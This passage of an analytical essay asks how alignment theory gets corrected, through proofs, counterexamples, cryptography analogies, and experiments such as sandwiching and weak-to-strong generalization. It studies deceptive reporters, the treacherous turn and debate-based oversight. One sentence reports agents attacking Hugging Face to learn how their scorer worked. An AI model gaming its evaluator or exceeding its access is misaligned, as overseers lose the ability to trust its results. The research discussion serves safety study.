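MIRI therefore seems to have suffered more from a wrong bet about how developers would build AI than from errors in its theory. The success of deep learning gave it feedback on that bet, and it changed its plans within a few years. More experiments in 2014 might have persuaded it to change sooner, but they would not have made the underlying problem easier. The advisers' warning about deep learning also looks correct so far. They judged the theory's relevance by comparing it with existing systems, without needing a superhuman one.

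### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing their theory of infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It starts from a weakness in the usual theory of learning, in which a Bayesian agent begins with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as it observes more. The standard guarantees of good performance hold only if the true environment is on the list. A real-world agent's list never includes the true environment, because the agent cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than itself.

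David Matolcsi, who studied the theory during a research fellowship, explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) how badly the usual guarantees can fail. In learning theory, an agent's regret is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any policy could achieve in the same environment. An agent learns a set of environments if its regret in each approaches zero as its lifespan grows and mistakes made while exploring matter less.

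In one example, an agent sees a 0 or a 1 on every turn and chooses between a high-loss action and a low-loss one. It considers only environments in which each observation depends on chance and the current action. Its policy is to play the high-loss action for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and the low-loss action ever after. In any of these environments, the chance that 20 observations in a row alternate like this is less than one in a million. The agent would play the high-loss action only about twice on average, so its regret is tiny and it passes the test. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it plays the high-loss action forever.

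Choosing the best possible policy for a given set of starting probabilities does not always help. Matolcsi describes an agent that sees a message in Morse code promising a reward if it keeps playing an action that is otherwise bad for it for a certain number of turns. The promise is false, and another one follows. With unfortunate starting probabilities, even an agent following the best policy falls for such messages during a substantial part of its life, because the worlds it considered possible did not include one that sends false messages.

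Infra-Bayesianism replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. A hypothesis might specify that every second observation is 0 and leave the others open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would also have to assign probabilities to the others. If the real world fits the hypothesis, the agent should eventually do at least as well as it could in the worst case under that hypothesis, however complicated the other observations are.

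Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees proved so far were "pretty weak", though he found it plausible that the theory brings researchers closer to the goal. A worst-case guarantee is of little use if the hypothesis includes some terrible worlds, even when the real one is benign. The real world is also full of traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences, and neither this theory nor ordinary learning theory has a good way to handle them.

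In a less technical companion essay, Matolcsi was mostly critical. He objected, among other things, that in a later version of the theory an agent can never prefer that a computation does not run, so it could not regard a simulation of torture as worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel had described this restriction themselves, and later work has tried to remove it. They have answered the complaint about weak guarantees mainly by proving more theorems. In 2024 and 2025 they published limits on how fast regret grows for agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions, first for simple repeated choices and then for a wider class of problems. Kosoy also defends the approach more broadly, arguing that tests on weak systems do not show how far their results extend, so researchers need a theory that does.

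The weak results of infra-Bayesianism seem to come from the difficulty of the mathematics rather than a lack of feedback. Matolcsi could test the theory's promises by constructing counterexamples, which took him only a few months and required no AI system. The theory could still describe agents that nobody builds. Dewey's test also applies to it, and so far none of its results has had much effect on how developers train models.

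### Knowing human values and wanting them

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, argued that language models had undermined part of the older case that AI is dangerous. Theorists at MIRI had long stressed how hard it is to state what people value. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out by blowing up the building. The wish left out most of what the person cared about, and a complete version would be enormously long.

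Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as most people can. Developers could therefore use a model's judgements as a working statement of human values, which he thought many people had expected to be much harder to obtain. He did not claim that this solved alignment. Developers would still have to make a system pursue those values.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that Barnett had misread the argument. They had always expected a superhuman system to understand human values, since understanding people is useful for almost any purpose. Their question was how to make it want what people want. They could cite *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a 2013 essay by their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger. MIRI repeats the point in its later statement, noting that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

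Barnett replied that MIRI had made two claims, one about what a system wants and one about how hard it is to write down a usable standard. He accepted that the first was still open and thought GPT-4 had weakened the second. MIRI can partly answer him with the Reddit experiment, in which heavy optimisation against a score learned from human judgements produced bad summaries. A standard that works on ordinary cases may fail when a capable system searches for whatever scores highest. But this claim is more specific than the one in the wish-granting story, and less pessimistic because it leaves open how far developers can improve the standard.

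Some people had expected language models to be competent. In a passage that Dewey quoted in 2017, Christiano argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He thought a system with a roughly right idea of what people want would ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, so it could correct its remaining mistakes.

GPT-4 provided feedback in this case, but it settled little. Nobody had written down beforehand which abilities in a language model would count against the older argument, so each side could find support in the same texts. Barnett has a good case that a natural reading of the early stories makes stating human values look like a central obstacle, but MIRI can also argue convincingly that it had distinguished an AI's knowledge of human values from its goals years before GPT-4. Neither a model's answers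 to moral questions nor its good behaviour in training can show what its goals are. The dispute was caused more by vague claims than by missing experiments, and theorists could have made the claims precise without running any.

### Words that carry an argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a related criticism of the vocabulary. He argued in 2022 and 2024 that words such as "reward", "agent" and "optimiser" bring in conclusions that nobody has established. His main example is "reward" in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by scoring its actions. In a simple version of the method, each action changes the model's weights θ by

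Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here R is the reward and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes the model more likely to take action a in situation s. Reward is a number that controls how strongly training reinforces an action. The formula does not imply that the model will represent this number, let alone pursue it. A model rewarded for picking up coins might learn to pursue coins, or shiny objects, or nothing that resembles a goal. Turner thinks many people predicted reward-seeking systems because the word "reward" suggests something desirable.

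Turner's own work is a second example. He and his colleagues proved that in many simple environments, the best policy for most goals is one that keeps options open, which they described as seeking power. He later warned that the theorem concerns optimal policies and provides little information about the policies that training actually produces. The proof was correct, but the word "policy" made it easy to misapply the result to trained systems. Kaufman had worried about this kind of gap between a theorem and an AI system in 2015.

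An argument can be right even if it uses a suggestive word. Defenders can replace "the model wants reward" with the claim that the model predicts how its developers will score each option and picks the one with the highest predicted score. Researchers can look for this behaviour in existing models. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test's scorer worked, which suggests that models can come to act on how people score them. The attack is evidence about those models that people who relied only on the word "reward" didn't have.

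Turner also complained that theorists rarely bet on their views, and that many of their standard ideas make no testable prediction until "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capabilities, has begun. However, he found the mistake about "reward" by reading the formula, without running an experiment. This shows that people can correct conceptual research by thinking more carefully about it.

### What theorists hold in 2025 and 2026

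Theorists now disagree about whether the early programmes failed or the field gave up on them too soon. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, published the first part of a retrospective, *What just happened?*, in August 2026. Part of his diagnosis, in a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, is that alignment researchers sacrificed clear thinking about advanced AI to fit in with the concepts of machine learning. In the second part, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argues that practical alignment work helped the three leading AI companies make their models more capable. If he is right, close contact with real models had a downside that is missing from the feedback-loop argument.

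In the discussion under the first part, one sceptic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory will need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, because powerful theories seem impossible until someone finds them. A subject may look messy only because nobody understands it yet. His examples are all successes, though, and he accepted that some fields have stayed messy. Another commenter added that only a few people had ever seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence.

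An early contributor to MIRI-style theory saw little connection between this work and the AI systems that developers are building now, and regarded it as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. His view carries some weight because he has no obvious reason to belittle a subject he helped to create. Others credited theorists with ideas that experimenters now study, including deceptive models and models that learn a different goal from the one their developers trained them on. Someone more favourable to the companies' practical approach named several mathematical theories of learning and agency that seemed promising, but said that none was ready to use in real systems. Ngo pointed out that none of them required hands-on work with language models.

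Some writers think language models have made part of the older theory obsolete. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* explains why certain earlier worries do not apply to these models. Its author has become more optimistic over the past five years, but guesses that researchers have done only 10% to 20% of the work and doubts they will finish before superhuman systems arrive.

Not all theorists expected AI to require a deep understanding of intelligence, though one explanation for the low standing of theory is that they did and developers managed without it. Christiano wrote in 2016 that large neural networks trained with existing methods might reach human-level ability, and that alignment research should concentrate on this possibility. He later founded a research centre that works mainly on theory and intends its methods for language models. He worked on paper without sharing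 MIRI's expectations about how developers would build AI.

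## Correcting errors by proof and counterexample

Turner and Matolcsi both corrected theoretical work without running a model. This counts against premise 2, the claim that only contact with the thing studied removes hidden errors. How strongly it counts depends on which errors can be corrected this way.

### What a proof checks

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions. It doesn't show that the definitions describe anything real. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a small example from alignment research. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger,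 U or 0. That is never less than the value of acting or of switching off:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6. A robot that maximises expected value will therefore leave the person in control of the switch.

Anyone can check the inequality, and no future AI system could refute it. But it assumes that the person decides correctly. If the person makes the wrong decision a share e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to ignore the person once e is above 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined human error themselves. In 2018 Ryan Carey added examples in which the robot has no reason to obey a shutdown command because a programmer misdescribed what it might value. The theorem still holds, but these counterexamples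 narrowed the conditions under which it applies. Nobody can prove that training will produce a robot that fits the theorem's description.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 mathematicians had to judge 722 manuscripts on 372 problems by an unfamiliar author, an internal AI model at OpenAI (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Only some of the work came with machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

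Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said that its own audit had found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the more than half that had no Lean verification.

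A Lean proof deserves more trust, but readers still have to check what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language, reports that around 45% of the manuscripts include some Lean code. It warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. One reason for testing is that in around 38 of 290 cases the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a social network. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

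The code can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the written proof. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the computer check is no evidence that the written argument is sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen nevertheless thinks that the code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

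Some mathematicians want more than a certificate even when the code and the paper agree. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but regards his belief as basically an appeal to authority. He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and Lean as a mechanised sceptic that cannot fully replace a human one. Working through a proof also improves a mathematician's intuitions about the subject, which a certificate does not do.

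A correct proof does not make a result important. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area; only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. In 2016, MIRI's reviewers similarly doubted whether its theorems were important.

The release is encouraging for alignment theory because a computer can now check long proofs faster than people can read them, which supports Carlsmith's optimism about automating formal research. But Lean will still accept proofs built on a flawed definition, such as a definition of honesty that leaves out some way of misleading people.

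### Proposing a method and trying to break it

Much alignment research is too informal for Lean, but counterexamples can still correct it. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a plausible method for aligning an AI system and thinking of a plausible story about how the method fails, which serves as a counterexample.

In practice, the researcher writes down a training procedure and imagines a case in which it produces a badly misaligned system. The researcher then fills in the story with what the model has learned, why training rewarded it, and what the model does later. Sometimes the details contradict one another, and the researcher has to try a different story. If the story holds together, the procedure has failed, and the researcher revises it or looks for a new one. The story doesn't have to be likely, because the procedure is supposed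 to work in every plausible case. The researcher can therefore use very simple or extreme cases, which are easier to reason about.

This choice of goal makes correction possible because one plausible counterexample, even an imagined one, refutes the claim that a procedure works in every plausible case. A thought experiment couldn't refute a forecast that the procedure will probably work on the systems that developers build. Christiano also hopes that a method that survives the search for counterexamples will work even if he is wrong about what AI will look like or how fast it will advance.

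He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work, meaning that nobody can think of a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. If the search failed, he expected it to identify some hard cases (simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable).

### The guarded diamond

The best-known application of the method is to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it holds. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the theory group Christiano founded.

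In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show if the machinery carries out a given plan. The system searches for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Under such a plan, a thief might still take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft in its internal calculations, but people see only the video, which looks fine.

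ARC therefore wants to train a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious way to train it is to reward it for agreeing with people in cases where they already know the answer. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in such training. One translates the information in the predictor's calculations into an honest answer. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

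| What happens | What the camera shows | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training on the first two cases cannot distinguish between the reporters. Adding the third does not help if its labelers are fooled, because they will mark the truthful answer as wrong. Developers need some reason to expect training to produce the truthful reporter.

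One proposal is to give people AI assistants that examine the video, suggest explanations and point out signs of tampering, so that people can label harder cases correctly. This would detect the photograph. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that has learned something about the world that people would not discover even with these assistants. Training adjusts the predictor's weights in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone understands the result, so it might find regularities that human science would miss because science advances through ideas people can understand. A plan could then hide the theft in a way that only such knowledge reveals. A reporter that says what the assisted people would believe would get every training case right but this case wrong.

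Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A reporter that predicts human belief has to contain a model of how people think, which sounds complicated, while a truthful one may only have to look up a fact the predictor has already computed. If the truthful reporter takes 5,000 lines of code and the model of human belief takes 20,000, a penalty on length favours the truthful reporter. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that uses concepts very unlike ours. It might not store "the diamond is in the vault" in any single place, and instead contain only a vast calculation about something like the behaviour of atoms. Translating that into ordinary language could take 50,000 lines, while the model of human belief still takes 20,000, so the same penalty would select the wrong reporter. The problem may get worse as predictors become more capable, since their concepts could move further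 from ours while people stay the same.

Finding these problems did not require building a vault. Each counterexample also shows which assumption the proposal needed, such as that translation stays simple as predictors improve, so experimenters have something specific to look for. ARC ran a public contest in early 2022 and paid out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but none of the 197 proposals solved the problem.

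### Who decides what is plausible

In mathematics, a counterexample refutes a claim conclusively because anyone can check that it satisfies the conditions. Researchers have no such check for whether an imagined predictor is plausible, so they rely on the kind of judgement that Kahneman and Klein trusted only after prolonged practice with clear feedback.

The judgement can go wrong in two ways. A researcher may reject a method because of a failure that would never occur. Someone who had assessed neural networks this way in 2000 would probably have given up on them, since it was plausible that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum. A researcher may also accept a method because nobody has thought of the way it fails, just as nobody thought for decades to look for adversarial examples. Christiano's target allows the second error, since he asks only that nobody can come up with a plausible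 failure, which depends on the imagination of the people looking.

The second error is more dangerous if developers rely on the method, but a larger and more varied group of critics makes it less likely. The first error mostly causes delay, although time may be short. The method is therefore better at removing bad proposals than at certifying good ones, which still makes it a weak form of correction.

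### Theory in 2025 and 2026

ARC has not solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Since 2022 it has mostly worked on a more mathematical version of the problem, which is to find explanations of why a network behaves as it does. In the vault example, when the predictor predicts that a diamond will be visible, the explanation is usually that a diamond is there. If a method could identify that explanation and detect when a prediction has a different one, it could raise an alarm without relying on a reporter's answer.

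Some of this work turns a vague hope into a statement that outsiders can try to disprove. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can be undone. About a million 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should turn about one in 1,000 of them, or about 1,000 in total, into outputs that also end in ten zeros. A circuit that does this for none of them is so improbable that something about its structure must be the reason. ARC conjectures that every such circuit, of any size, has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the program would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. A mathematician could refute this without any opinion about AI. Even a proof would not show whether trained networks have explanations that anyone can find. Matolcsi published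 a series in 2025 on the obstacles to finding them.

Later in 2025 ARC set a more concrete goal. Developers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs. ARC wants to make such estimates from the network's weights, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. Researchers can measure how well a method does this on any network they have. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had yet to explain fully. Current language models have many millions of times more parameters, so the theory is still far from its intended use, but researchers now get feedback on it from small experiments as well as from counterexamples.

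Work on debate between models has also advanced through objection and revision. When people tried versions of debate among themselves, they found that a dishonest debater could divide a false claim into so many parts that neither side could say which part was wrong. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules so that one model breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that honest argument can succeed under these rules with a practical amount of computing, provided the main claim does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The proof removes the old objection for arguments that meet this condition. Experiments are needed to find out how many arguments about real AI systems meet it, and researchers have tested other forms of debate with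 weak judges.

### Ciphers for a computer nobody has built

Cryptographers also design defenses against machines that do not exist yet. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that came to protect most internet traffic. Nobody has built one big enough, but cryptographers have spent years on post-quantum cryptography, ciphers that run on ordinary computers and should withstand an attacker with a quantum one. They can't wait for the machine, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it exists.

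In a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky compared alignment to computer security and argued that both need people who look for ways a design could fail. Post-quantum cryptography is a closer analogy for the feedback-loop argument, since its designers can't test their work against the large quantum computers it is meant to resist.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for candidates in 2016 and accepted 69 into the first round. The designs were public, and anyone could try to break them. Many of the designers were leading experts, yet attackers had broken nearly half of the 69 by 2023, according to a count by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. He counted a design as broken if at least one proposed version was weaker than its designers had claimed. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final group when Ward Beullens showed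 in early 2022 that he could recover a secret key for one version in a weekend on a laptop.

SIKE lasted a little longer. It rested on a method published in 2011, in which the secret is a route between two mathematical curves. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for further study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. For two people to agree on a key, each also had to publish where their secret route takes certain points. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the route.

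SIKE's designers also had a proof. It showed that anyone who broke the scheme could solve a particular mathematical problem, which the designers believed was hard. Castryck and Decru solved it. The proof was valid but its assumption was false, which can also happen with a theorem in alignment. However, attackers knew from the proof which problem to work on, and their attack showed that the weakness came from extra information SIKE made public. The problem still appeared to be hard without that information, and cryptographers continued to build other schemes on that version of it.

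Neither attack used a quantum computer. A quantum computer can do anything an ordinary one can, so a cipher that a laptop breaks is not safe from a quantum attacker. A cipher that survives every laptop may still fall to a quantum method, and cryptographers have to reason on paper to check for that. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that threatened the mathematical problems behind NIST's main choices. No existing machine could run it. Within about eight days, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in one step, and Chen acknowledged that he could not fix it. Readers had corrected an error in an algorithm that nobody could test by running it, and premise 2 implies that this should not happen.

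### What cryptographers have that alignment researchers lack

Cryptographers have an exact definition of success. For the kind of scheme SIKE was, the standard definition is a game. The attacker sees an encrypted key along with a second string of bits, which is either the real key or random, with equal chances. The attacker may ask to have other encrypted keys opened, and then guesses which kind of string it is. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker can make

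|P(correct guess) − 1/2|

more than negligibly large. Everyone can therefore agree on whether an attack succeeded. ARC has no comparable definition of what a model knows, so people can dispute whether a given reporter has told the truth about it.

The game also formally specifies what the attacker sees, what it may ask for and how much computing it can use. In alignment, the nearest thing to an attacker is whatever model training might produce, and there are no agreed limits on what that model could be like. If theorists consider too narrow a range of models, they will approve methods that fail, but if they allow for any model at all, probably no method can pass.

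Outsiders also have good reasons to try to break a cipher. A successful attack can make a young cryptographer's reputation, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a reduced version of SIKE. ARC's contest mainly rewarded new proposals, and ARC's own staff judged which counterexamples defeated them. The reward for attacks is the easiest of cryptography's advantages to copy. A funder could pay critics for finding plausible failures in published alignment methods, though without an exact definition of failure it would still need judges to decide which findings counted.

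Cryptographers did not always have these advantages either. People designed ciphers for centuries without saying exactly what it meant for one to be secure. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the first rigorous definition for public-key encryption in 1982, and the game above derives from it. They arrived at it by thinking about what an eavesdropper should be unable to learn, which would count as conceptual research in alignment. Their definition made much of the later feedback possible. We don't yet know whether anyone can define an aligned system as precisely, and privacy may have been easier to define.

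## Using present models as stand-ins for superhuman ones

A superhuman system would be hard to supervise because it would know more than its supervisors. Researchers can create a similar difficulty now by choosing supervisors who know less than an existing model. Cotra proposed in 2021 that alignment researchers practise this way, and her proposal directly challenges premise 3. On her view, a present model can stand in for a far more capable superhuman system as long as it is more capable than its own supervisors.

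Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3. The model had processed a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, so it might imitate a confused stranger as readily as a doctor. The challenge was to get the model's best advice, and to check that it was the best, when the people checking knew less about medicine than the model did.

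Cotra calls such a model narrowly superhuman even if it outperforms only some people. She preferred fuzzy tasks like this one to Go, where the rules give AlphaGo Zero an exact score to train on.

### Sandwiching

Cotra named her suggested experiment "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people, one that knows less than the model about some task and one that knows more. The less expert group has to train or question the model until the results are as good as the experts would have achieved. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, with professional programmers as the experts. The experts only mark the results at the end, and none of their answers enter the training data.

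The experiment would show little if the experts took part earlier. Developers can already improve a model's medical advice by training it on doctors' answers, but that doesn't help them supervise a model that knows more than any doctor. The less expert group may use any method that doesn't draw on the experts' knowledge, such as having other models split a hard question into easier ones. Cotra saw no particular reason why a method that worked for people at several skill levels and on several kinds of task would stop working when models became slightly better than the best experts.

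John Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that works across domains would require major conceptual progress. He argued that people had faced very similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law has to explain to a lawyer what a contract should achieve, and even with a good lawyer will usually end up with a worse contract than an owner who knows the law. Wentworth expected most impressive-looking solutions to avoid the hard part of the problem, because it is easier to make answers look good to people than to make them good.

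Cotra agreed that sandwiching might require conceptual progress, but thought that trying it could help produce that progress. She also thought researchers had put too little effort into the problem to know whether it was easy or very hard. Another reader pointed out that a business owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. A year of study is too expensive for most contracts, but AI assistants might provide the equivalent cheaply.

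Sandwiching also needs a standard that both groups accept. Experts and the public may disagree about abortion, or about how much people should give to charity, without either group being wrong. A method that led the public to the experts' answers on such questions would not obviously be a success.

Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected. He liked the idea of testing whether a method stops a model from fooling easily fooled people, with people who are harder to fool checking the answers. He objected to assuming that a successful method would also work on a superhuman system. The method might have worked only because the model could not yet understand human psychology in detail, because training had searched only weakly for answers that please the judges, or because the model met the same kinds of situation in testing as in training. All of these conditions could fail with a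 superhuman system, so he wanted researchers to list them whenever they reported a success.

He would also have preferred researchers to find GPT-3's medical knowledge inside the network and make the model apply it, instead of only rewarding good answers. Cotra welcomed both approaches but doubted that existing tools for inspecting networks would still work on a model whose concepts people do not share.

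Sandwiching does not directly address the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well only until it can act freely. Cotra conceded this, but expected small-scale deception to appear in weaker models first. She thought researchers who understood how those models generalise could look for it in the tasks where it was most likely. This reply depends on continuity between weaker and stronger models. She added that few other lines of research tackled the treacherous turn directly, and that more ordinary failures accounted for a significant part of the risk from AI.

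### People with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported a simplified sandwiching experiment at Anthropic. They hired ten participants, who could question an often mistaken chatbot in any way they liked. Half answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. The other half answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story.

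| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| People with the chatbot, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimates from earlier work) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. They learned to trust its statements of fact but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. In the reading task, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

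Participants' confidence was less reliable than their answers. When their combined vote on an exam question was at maximum confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it. A developer deciding whether a powerful system is safe to release would need a much lower error rate.

Bowman and colleagues list several ways the experiment was easier than the real problem. They told participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do when supervising a superhuman system, although accuracy barely improved with practice. Questions like these are common on the web, so the model probably had some training in the task. The researchers also excluded the best participant from each group, one of whom had scored 84% on the exam questions without help. Both knew too much to serve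 as non-experts, but leaving them out could hide cases where the chatbot was no help.

The longer-term aim is to find methods that the less expert group can apply correctly on the first attempt, before experts check the results, across many tasks and increasingly capable models. Such experiments would show how often people wrongly believe they have aligned a model. That error rate is highly relevant to Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, and researchers can measure it without a superhuman system.

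### Strong models with weak teachers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it labeled wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision, which they called its ceiling.

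They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the large model is right 72% of the time after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 60%, of the gap. A large model that copied every mistake would recover nothing. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps and measure, which other researchers have adopted.

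Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The large models nearly always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts on different tasks:

- Across 22 sets of language questions, the largest model recovered about 25% of the gap when the smallest one taught it. With an extra training term that strengthened the large model's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, it recovered nearly 80%.
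- On chess puzzles, models could recover over 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Training a series of models of increasing size, each of which taught the next, improved the results.
- When predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

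The preference task is the most relevant to alignment, because developers use such predictions as the learned score when they train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's training on human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further improvements. Researchers had already argued this from theory, but the experiment could have counted against their argument if the large models had recovered most of the gap.

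It also partly tested a worry from ARC's vault example, that a model might learn to say what its supervisors believe rather than what it knows. A model with unlimited training data would, in theory, learn to copy its teacher's labels perfectly, including the mistakes. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. But on language questions, larger students copied these mistakes less than smaller ones did, which is more encouraging than ARC's theory would suggest.

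This encouraging trend may not transfer to superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues point out that such systems will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they will have trained on human writing. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the answers of the small model that taught it, so it may have been less likely to copy its teacher than a superhuman system would be to copy people. GPT-4's training text also contained good human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones. The weak labels may therefore only have had to draw out knowledge that people had already written down, whereas a future system will have no written superhuman answers to learn from.

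Burns and colleagues made a first attempt to remove the second difference. They took a newer model that had learned from images without labels and trained it on labels produced by AlexNet, an old image classifier. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet. But labelling photographs is far simpler than making the judgements people would want from a superhuman system.

Both differences make the experiment easier than the real problem. A method that fails in it is therefore unlikely to work on a superhuman system, unless it failed only because present models are too weak to use it. Success is weaker evidence than failure. People supervising a superhuman system on questions they can't answer also couldn't calculate the PGR, because they would have no correct answers to find the ceiling with. The OpenAI team had correct answers and used them many times while developing its methods, but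 it set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for the final tests.

### Debate with weaker judges

Debate is another way to supervise a stronger model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two models read a story and argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were accurate. A judge who had not read the story then chose between the answers.

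For comparison, the researchers tried "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They assigned the model the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
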